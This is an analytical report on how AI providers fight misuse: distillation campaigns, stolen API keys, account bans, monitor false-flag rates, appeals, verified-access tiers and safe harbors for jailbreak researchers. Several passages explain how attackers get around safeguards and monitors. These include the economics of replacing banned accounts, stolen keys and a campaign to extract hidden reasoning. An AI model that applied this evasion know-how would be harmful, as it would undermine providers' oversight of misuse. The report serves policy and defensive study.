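Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and most of the evidence behind its account totals is private. Other US sources make similar accusations. OpenAI has complained of distillation since early 2025, and Google publicly described the problem in 2026. On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued an advisory that named StepFun and five companies on Anthropic's list. The agencies alleged campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, but they may have relied partly on the developers' own data, so their findings may not be fully independent.

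None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment. Alibaba had not replied to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when the newspaper published Chen and Zhang's (2026) report on the June letter, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Chen and Zhang quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, who called the accusation an attempt to hold back China's progress and said distillation was common across the industry.

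In a statement summarized in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled US models and argued that distillation is common among companies in both countries. After the September advisory, China called the allegations unfounded and threatened to retaliate against any measures based on them, according to MLex's *China rebuffs US AI-distillation allegations, vows countermeasures* (2026).

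In July, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers quickly objected that there was little evidence that distillation was behind Moonshot's new Kimi K3 (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Fable 5 had been available for fewer than 20 days when Moonshot released K3 on July 16. The accusation also goes further than Anthropic's September report, which describes Moonshot's campaign as aimed at Opus models and connects only Zhipu with Fable. This makes the claim about Fable 5 doubtful, though it does not clear Moonshot of distilling Claude.

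### Stolen keys and Storm-2139

Attackers who steal access often use a business customer's *API key*, a secret code that identifies the customer's software to the provider. Anyone who has the key can send requests billed to the customer, so these attackers do not need a reseller to open accounts for them.

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that people were using customers' keys to generate prohibited images through its Azure OpenAI Service, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. The customers had left the keys exposed on public websites. Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139. Its members altered the services and resold access to others, who made nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025).

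Closing the accounts would have punished the customers, so Microsoft sued ten people in December 2024 and obtained a court order that let it seize a website connected to the group. When the court unsealed the filings in January, some members blamed one another and others published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers, according to The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI used in deepfake scheme*. Microsoft then amended its complaint to name developers in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*. It also prepared to refer cases to the police.

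Unlike a ban, the lawsuit attached real names to the misuse and could lead to criminal charges. The members' reaction suggests that at least some of them took it seriously. Microsoft's account gives no count of misuse before and after the lawsuit, so the effect on other thieves is unknown. A lawsuit is also slow and expensive, and about five months passed between the discovery and the complaint. US courts will also find it much harder to reach a defendant in Iran than one in Britain.

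Anthropic has seen similar thefts by the criminals linked to ShinyHunters, who stole AI keys during several intrusions. While using one of these keys for three weeks, they broke into a French retail chain, probed another company and continued an attack on a nonprofit. A member of the group collected exposed credentials automatically and in bulk, so finding another probably took almost no extra effort.

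Stolen keys change both parts of Debenedetti and colleagues' cost formula. The attacker pays nothing for ordinary queries, because the victim gets the bill, and each flag costs the attacker only a share of what it took to buy or steal the key. If a stolen key cost $10 and survived 100 flags, each flag would cost ten cents. The victim could lose far more, from the fees and from the disruption when the provider cancels a key that the victim's own software uses.

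Help Net Security notes that requests made with a stolen key look ordinary one at a time. The provider can, however, compare them with the real customer's normal behavior. If a law firm's key is suddenly used to ask about network intrusions at three in the morning, that should stand out even if no single question is prohibited. Such checks mainly limit the damage, because thieves have little reason to fear losing a key unless they put a lot of effort into obtaining it.

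### Why the jailbreak searcher has more to lose

These cases suggest that bans may not stop well-funded attackers, but distillers have several advantages over someone searching for a jailbreak.

Most importantly, a distiller can ask for ordinary things. By the June letter's figures, Alibaba's accounts had about 1,150 exchanges each. In the earlier examples, a classifier flagged half of a jailbreak searcher's queries and the provider closed each account after ten flags, so an account lasted 20 queries. The searcher would use up accounts almost 60 times as fast as the distiller. At $1 an account, the searcher would pay five cents per query, while the distiller would pay less than a tenth of a cent.

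Distillers also benefit from every exchange. If Anthropic closes an account after 1,000 answers, the distiller keeps all 1,000 and can train on them. Someone searching for a jailbreak mostly learns which attempts fail until one works, so an early ban denies them more of what they wanted than it denies a distiller.

In one of the distillation cases, an AI company searched for ways to make Claude reveal its hidden reasoning, much as an attacker searches for a jailbreak. It sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique. Claude's safeguards stopped the vast majority, but some techniques worked, and the company used those in a larger campaign. If 11,000 of the requests had been flagged and the company had lost one account for every ten flags, the search would have used up 1,100 accounts. A network of 20,000 accounts could easily have supplied them.

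The failure of bans to stop distillation shows that determined organizations can obtain accounts by the thousand and replace them quickly, but not that monitoring would miss someone searching for a jailbreak, whose queries are much more suspicious. The 33,000 accounts in the earlier calculation for the UK AI Security Institute's automated attack are only about a third more than Anthropic says Alibaba's operators used in six weeks. A state agency or a rich criminal group could probably buy access from the same resellers. The price of accounts will not deter such an attacker, so bans have to work by exposing and interrupting the search.

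However, resellers may be reluctant to serve customers who search for jailbreaks. A customer who gets accounts banned every 20 queries is expensive to keep, particularly if other customers share those accounts. The platform for life scientists already kept prohibited biology requests away from Claude. Its operator may have wanted mainly to spare customers from refusals, but the screening also protected its accounts. If other resellers screen requests to avoid bans, they do some of the screening that the provider would otherwise have to do.

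Successful distillation could also make bans less effective against other attackers. If a company distills Claude into a model that anyone can download, the capability gap between monitored and open-weight models shrinks, and so does the most an attacker can lose by being banned. Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can pass on dangerous abilities in biology or cybersecurity even when the copied exchanges contain very little about those subjects, and that Claude's safeguards do not carry over. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, but the argument would apply to any attacker who can switch to the copy.

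### Measures against the networks

Anthropic now tries to identify the organization behind a group of suspicious accounts before acting, so that it can close them together. But if an investigation finds only part of a network, the rest remains available, as Alibaba's move to a second pool showed.

Payment and identity checks can make it harder to replace banned accounts. Anthropic has strengthened verification for its education, security-research and startup programs, which resellers had often exploited. It can also require proof of identity if an account shows signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans the account if the user does not provide it. Anthropic does not report how many accounts have failed this check. Someone using a key stolen from a business may avoid the check, because the account belongs to a real customer.

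Resellers can move between providers, so companies gain from sharing what they know. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun to cooperate against distillation, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in Ukrainian by Сизов (2026), *Китайці стверджують, що не крали іноземні ШІ технології*. The September advisory called on cloud companies, and services that pass requests to many models, to join in, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. Their help matters because requests sent through an intermediary may lack the information that would identify the sender.

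Providers can also make answers less useful to copy. Claude now summarizes its internal reasoning instead of showing it in full, and Anthropic introduced further protections for that reasoning with Fable 5.1. Zhipu's switch away from Fable is the clearest reported effect of any safeguard on a distiller. Zhipu could replace a lost account, but the new account returned the same degraded answers.

The three agencies suggested going further by secretly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. This cannot deter a company that does not know about it. If providers announced that they sometimes did this, distillers would have reason to distrust every answer they received, but so would innocent customers. The Next Web also points out that anyone wrongly suspected would get worse answers with no way of knowing.

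Legal penalties could affect a company that treats account bans as a business expense. But Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that US export controls did not cover unauthorized distillation as of June 2026. Microsoft could pursue individuals who had stolen its customers' keys, but a case against a large Chinese company would also risk the retaliation that China threatened in September.

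## Legitimate users and researchers who are flagged or banned

Attackers are so rare that even an accurate monitor flags many more harmless sessions than dangerous ones. Closing every account at its first flag could greatly hinder resellers and their customers, but almost all of the closed accounts would belong to innocent people.

### Why most flags are wrong

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) measured these errors for a monitor they built at Reflection AI. The monitor uses the numbers that the company's Beam model computes as it processes text to score how harmful the session looks at each word or part of a word. It flags the session if any score exceeds a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that the monitor would flag at most 5 percent of a difficult set of harmless sessions.

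The monitor flagged 18 of 3,217 harmless coding sessions (0.56 percent) in a separate dataset. The researchers also replayed recorded attacks that had gotten past Beam's own safeguards. Without the monitor, at least one attack succeeded for 77 of the 88 harmful behaviors tested. With it, 16 behaviors still had at least one successful attack that went unflagged. An automated attacker developed these attacks without facing the monitor, so someone who could practice against it would probably find more gaps.

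The share of flags that point to a real attacker is

share = (m × d) / (m × d + b × f)

Here m is the number of malicious sessions, d is the share of them that the monitor flags, b is the number of harmless sessions, and f is the share of those that it flags by mistake. If f is 0.56 percent, a million harmless sessions produce 5,600 false flags. If there are also ten malicious sessions and the monitor catches them all, about 1 in 561 flagged sessions is malicious. The earlier Fable 5 example gave a similar result with ten times as many attackers, because its classifiers flagged far more sessions.

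Only fewer false flags would improve this result, because the monitor in the example already catches every attacker. At a stricter setting, Alfano and colleagues' monitor flagged 0.09 percent of the coding sessions. At that rate, there would be 900 false flags per million, and one flag in 91 would be correct. But a stricter monitor also misses more attacks. On single requests about cybersecurity, the stricter setting lowered the false-flag rate from 5.73 to 2.00 percent, but it also lowered the share of harmful requests detected from 78.7 to 67.6 percent.

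At the 5.73 percent rate, a security professional would collect about 11 false flags from only 200 requests like those in the test, enough to lose an account under the ten-flag rule used in earlier examples. A programmer whose sessions resembled the harmless coding sessions would need about 1,800 of them to collect ten. The security requests came from a test for wrongful refusals, so they probably look more suspicious than most security work. Even so, a rule that is safe for most customers can wrongly ban security professionals.

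### How caution helps attackers

Providers therefore wait for repeated flags, have people review them, or do both. OpenAI considers the severity of a violation and any earlier violations before it acts, according to its *Transparency & content moderation*. Anthropic warns API customers when violations across their account pass a threshold, according to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*.

Both precautions make bans slower and less certain. An attacker who triggers a flag on half of their queries gets about 20 queries from each account if the provider bans at the tenth flag, but only two if it bans at the first. Tolerating nine flags to protect innocent users therefore cuts the attacker's account costs by a factor of ten. The UK AI Security Institute's automated attack, which used up 33,000 accounts in the earlier calculation, would have used up 330,000 under a one-flag rule.

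Human review is limited by staff time. If each of the 5,610 flags took ten minutes to review, one person working 40 hours a week would need more than five months. If a company could review only a fifth of the flags and couldn't tell which were most serious, each flagged attacker would have a four-in-five chance of escaping review.

Retraining the classifier to make fewer mistakes avoids this trade-off. Anthropic did this with Fable 5's biology classifier after rewriting the rules behind it to describe in detail which harmless uses are exempt. The August 2026 update cut the number of harmless biology queries that Fable 5 passed to a weaker model by roughly 85 percent, according to Park. The same cut in the example above would leave 840 false flags, and one flag in 85 would be correct. However, scientists in virology, toxicology and molecular design gained little, because Fable 5 still passed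 queries in those fields to the weaker model, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*.

### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans, how many appeals it receives and how many bans it overturns. The first row below comes from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025). The appeal figures in the second row come from *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, an article that quotes the company's January 2026 report.

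| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, Anthropic's bans rose about eightfold and its reversals about 25-fold. In the first half of 2026, it reversed about 230 bans a day. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, or become more willing to correct them.

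Wrongful bans probably number more than 42,000, because some people who lose an account unfairly never appeal. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, the total would be about 1.2 million. That is almost certainly too high, since innocent users have more reason to appeal than resellers do. The figures also don't show how many of these users Anthropic wrongly suspected of seeking a jailbreak.

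OpenAI's figures are not useful for comparison. Its European report for 2025 counts warnings as suspensions, according to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*.

Some wrongful bans result from technical faults. On June 5, 2026, OpenAI announced that an error had wrongly suspended some accounts, and it restored access the same day, according to Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026). In *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, the company's support staff acknowledged a fault that had wrongly deactivated accounts, and a user complained that OpenAI was rejecting appeals without explanation.

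In other cases, the user never learns the reason. In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, an agricultural company described losing access to Claude and wondered whether conversations about fertilizer or GPS satellites were to blame. Its administrators could no longer see the company's usage or bills, and it got no reply from Anthropic. In November 2026, ChatGPT users reported sudden bans and appeals that OpenAI rejected within minutes, according to *ChatGPT deactivates accounts without warning, even Pro* (2026). One user was reportedly enrolled in OpenAI's access program for security specialists. These claims come from the banned users themselves, and some of the bans may have been justified.

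Customers who do not know what caused a ban may avoid any subject that might have caused it. Explaining each ban in detail would help them, but it would also show attackers what the monitor had detected.

A ban can also harm an innocent user much more than an attacker, particularly if the account gives access to other services. In November 2026, a developer lost his whole Google account while trying to use Antigravity, one of the company's AI products. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Google called the suspension a mistake by its anti-hijacking systems and said it had nothing to do with AI use. Google also said that people who misuse Gemini or Antigravity lose only that service, and only after a warning. Closing the whole account would be a far harsher penalty because the user would also lose their email and photos, but it would do the same damage to anyone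 flagged by mistake.

### Access for people who prove who they are

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer verified professionals looser safeguards. OpenAI's program for security work, Daybreak, has two tiers, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three:

| Tier | Who can join | Main benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Individuals and organizations | Fewer refusals from some GPT-6 models |
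| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Organizations | Fewer refusals from more models, including GPT-6 Astra, and access to specialist cyber models |
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Individuals and organizations | Help with incident response, malware analysis and confirming vulnerabilities |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organizations, up to 75 users | Help with authorized break-in tests and writing exploits |
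| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organizations, up to 25 users | Help with authorized tests of critical systems such as power grids |

All three Anthropic tiers include Mythos models. An individual applying for Defense Access has to pass Anthropic's identity check, and the company aims to decide within two days. Anthropic and the US government review each application for Specialized Access together.

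According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, OpenAI requires individuals to pass an identity check that includes a government ID, have a paid plan, and sign in with a physical security key.

Biology programs are more restrictive. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is open to organizations that can prove their identity and show that the research fits their mission. OpenAI's *Request access* says that only eligible institutions can use GPT-Rosalind, a separate model for life scientists. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* says the company is working with the US government to give life scientists access to Mythos-class models, and has enrolled the first participants. Other biologists and chemists have to use Anthropic's Opus models for professional work.

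OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's ordinary safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a forum thread, a diabetes researcher complained of extra checks on every message and occasional blocks on harmless requests. The researcher also objected that small laboratories often cannot get institutional access and that many scientists pay for their own accounts.

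Verification makes the remaining flags more likely to be correct. Suppose half of the 5,600 false flags came from security professionals, and the provider stopped flagging their approved work once it had verified them. That would leave 2,800 false flags, and one flag in 281 would be correct instead of one in 561. The provider could then require fewer flags before acting against other users.

The eligibility rules for Red Team Access make a ban harder to get around. A small testing firm without a recognized accreditation can qualify only if it has a business registration at least a year old, at least two certified testers, and recent evidence of client work. An attacker banned after gaining access through a shell company would need another company that met the same conditions. A newly registered one would take a year to become eligible, whereas resellers replace ordinary accounts within hours.

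OpenAI's biology terms make false information on the application a breach of contract, and OpenAI can end access without a refund and sue. The customer must also cover third parties' claims if someone uses its access in violation of the terms. An organization using its real name has a reputation, staff and money to lose, so even a small chance of a ban may deter it.

People who never apply face none of these penalties. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the company does not expect the checks to prevent all misuse. Attackers may also steal verified accounts, which are worth more than ordinary ones. Anthropic therefore requires members' API keys to expire within seven days, and from December 15, 2026, it will no longer allow long-lived keys for Defense Access. This limits how long a thief can use a stolen key, whereas the extra harm from banning a verified account would fall mostly on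 its rightful owner.

Verified users also lose more from a wrongful decision. OpenAI removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue because of a technical fault in its verification process. It apologized and invited them to reapply, but did not guarantee that they would regain access. Its support staff cannot override a verification decision.

Approved work can still trigger false flags. In an email to a member of its program, Anthropic (2026) offers a form for reporting blocks on approved work.

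### Honest testers have more to lose

These programs help people whose work resembles a software attack or research on a dangerous pathogen. They do less for people who want to test an AI model's own safeguards, which is what the bans are meant to discourage.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that such bans discourage honest researchers from investigating weaknesses that criminals go on exploiting. Researchers usually work under their own names and need their accounts for other work. In the earlier example, each jailbreak attempt had about a 22 percent chance of leading to a ban. An attacker using a $1 account would lose an average of 22 cents per attempt, while a researcher whose ban also meant losing $5,000 worth of work would lose an average of about $1,100. The $5,000 figure is invented, but the difference would be large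 under almost any realistic assumptions.

Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing work. The artist lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and Midjourney made it harder to open new accounts by blocking payment cards and email addresses.

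Bans also affected which models and subjects researchers chose to study. Much of the independent testing that Longpre and colleagues knew of involved Meta's Llama models, partly because researchers could run them on their own computers without risking an account. Some researchers also chose less sensitive subjects. If researchers avoid testing for the most dangerous weaknesses, the provider may first learn of them from an attack.

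Much of this evidence comes from informal discussions among the researchers and their colleagues. They admit that the sample leaves out people who were deterred altogether. Providers have the same difficulty counting deterred attackers. Bans have not stopped outside testing, as FAR.AI's comparison of four companies' models shows. But FAR.AI is an established organization that also tests models for developers, and a student working alone has less protection.

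Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two commitments. Under a *legal safe harbor*, companies would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for reporting weaknesses. Under a *technical safe harbor*, companies would try not to penalize those researchers' accounts and would restore any they had closed by mistake. Companies would not be the only ones to decide what counts as good faith.

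An attacker can claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues reply that the legal protection would depend on what the person had actually done, so a criminal could not rely on it. That works for lawsuits, which come afterward, but less well for bans, which have to come before the user gets a dangerous answer because the provider cannot take it back.

There are two proposals for handling researchers' accounts. Universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse through their access keys, or companies could offer independently reviewed appeals after a suspension. Approval in advance is safer because companies could continue monitoring and would know who is behind each account, but it could exclude people without the right connections. Appeals are open to more people, but they leave the researcher without an account until the appeal is decided.

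OpenAI read an early draft of the paper by Longpre and colleagues and then extended its existing safe harbor to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety. The researchers thought the safe harbor's scope was still somewhat unclear.

Two years later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that researchers still had few safe ways to report a jailbreak. Looking for harmful answers breaks AI companies' usage policies, and the companies often exclude jailbreaks from the channels that protect people who report ordinary security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI evidence of a universal jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

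AI companies can answer that they already arrange for outsiders to test their safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic pay bounties for jailbreaks, and some testers, such as the UK AI Security Institute, have used accounts exempt from bans. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* invites experienced testers to apply. These arrangements let a company keep strict rules for the public while learning from skilled attackers.

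But the companies choose who takes part, and their bounties for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks require participants to sign nondisclosure agreements. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that these agreements can stop a researcher from warning another company that a jailbreak also works on its model, even after the first company has fixed it. Both have a professional interest in easier disclosure, but the terms they quote support their objection. Anthropic's terms bar participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without its consent.

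Anthropic's newer program for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open. Anyone can report a jailbreak without signing an agreement, share it with other affected companies, and publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. The program does not pay for reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want similar programs for other dangerous subjects, and eventually an independent clearinghouse that would check researchers' identities, judge the severity of each jailbreak, and notify every affected company. Such programs make reporting safer, but a researcher could still lose an account while searching for a jailbreak unless the company also promised not to ban people for good-faith testing.

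### The privacy objection

Innocent users who are flagged can lose their privacy as well as their accounts. In the example with ten attackers, reviewers who opened every flagged session would read 560 innocent sessions for each malicious one. Some of the innocent sessions would contain medical questions, trade secrets or unpublished research.

When Anthropic checks a user's identity, it may also store a scan of their ID, a photo or video, and facial measurements, according to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*. An ID can also reveal facts unrelated to misuse, such as nationality. In October 2026, Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, reported that Anthropic had suspended their accounts after identity checks, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). Anthropic had not confirmed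 that nationality was the reason.

AI companies say their staff read conversations only in limited cases. Anthropic also logs that access and lets some large customers keep the data themselves. These measures do protect users, but the strongest are for businesses. People with personal accounts have to trust the provider to store their data safely and look at it only when necessary.

Gleave's proposed deposit would avoid identity checks, but false flags would cost innocent users money. If Anthropic had kept a $100 deposit for each of the 42,000 bans it later overturned, it would have owed those users $4.2 million in refunds. Wrongly banned users who never appealed would have lost their deposits for good.
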